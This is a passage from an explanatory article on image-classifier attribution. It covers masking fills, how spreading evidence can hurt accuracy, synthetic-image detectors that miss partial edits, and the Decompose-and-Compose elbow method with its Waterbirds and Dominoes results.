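| Tolerates grey only | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Tolerates every fill | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tolerates grey, evidence now spread | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting the background loss from the head loss gives 4 for the first three networks and 1 for the last, whichever fill the experimenter uses, so only the last has become less dependent on the head. The subtraction assumes that the fill does the same harm in both places, which may not be true if it looks stranger on a bird than on a tree. The assumption is more plausible if two fills give similar differences.

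### Whether evidence should be spread

Even when training does spread the evidence, it may produce a worse classifier. Suppose two woodpecker species differ only in their beaks. If the beak is hidden in half the training images, nothing in those images separates the species, and a guess is right half the time. Accuracy over all the images can then be at most 75%, unless the network memorizes photographs or uses coincidences, such as a background that is more common for one species. CutMix can also produce misleading labels. If a pasted rectangle covers 30% of the picture and replaces one species' beak with the other's, the label still gives 70% to the species whose beak was replaced.

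Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a photograph of a fence. Their network's heat map spread from the fence to the house behind it, because houses often appear with fences and stayed visible when the fence was hidden during training.

Relying on evidence spread across the image can also be wrong for detectors of synthetic images when someone has edited only part of a photograph. If three of 64 crops are synthetic and score 0.99 while the other 61 score 0.05, the average is 0.09 and the detector classifies the image as real. Zhang and colleagues state that such partial edits are outside the scope of their method. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that general-purpose detectors fail to locate edited regions and respond instead to traces of the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the entire image. Those widespread traces reflect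 how software processed the picture, not which part was generated.

A masking curve can show which regions predict a class, but not whether a classifier should use them. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) masks the lowest-ranked pixels first, in steps of 20% of the image, and records the classifier's loss. The loss usually stays low while unimportant pixels disappear, then rises sharply when the masking reaches the pixels the classifier relies on. The method divides the image at this bend, or *elbow*, and treats the pixels still visible there as the predictive region.

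They compared these regions with the true causes of the labels in two artificial data sets. In Waterbirds, the network's attribution map gave higher scores to the birds than to the backgrounds, so the predictive region was mostly causal. In Dominoes, each image combines a handwritten digit with a small photograph that determines the label. The map gave higher scores to the digits, which usually match the label in training, so the predictive region was mostly a shortcut.

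The elbow can also miss redundant evidence. If either a woodpecker's head or its wing is enough to identify it, and the map ranks the head first, the method puts the wing in the unpredictive region.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues make the classifier less dependent on shortcuts by pasting the supposed causal region of one image onto the remaining region of an image from another class, then retraining the last layer on the combinations. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 89.2% on Dominoes. For each data set, they had to try treating the predictive region first as the cause and then as the shortcut. They kept the version with the better worst-group accuracy on validation images labeled with both the shortcut and the class.
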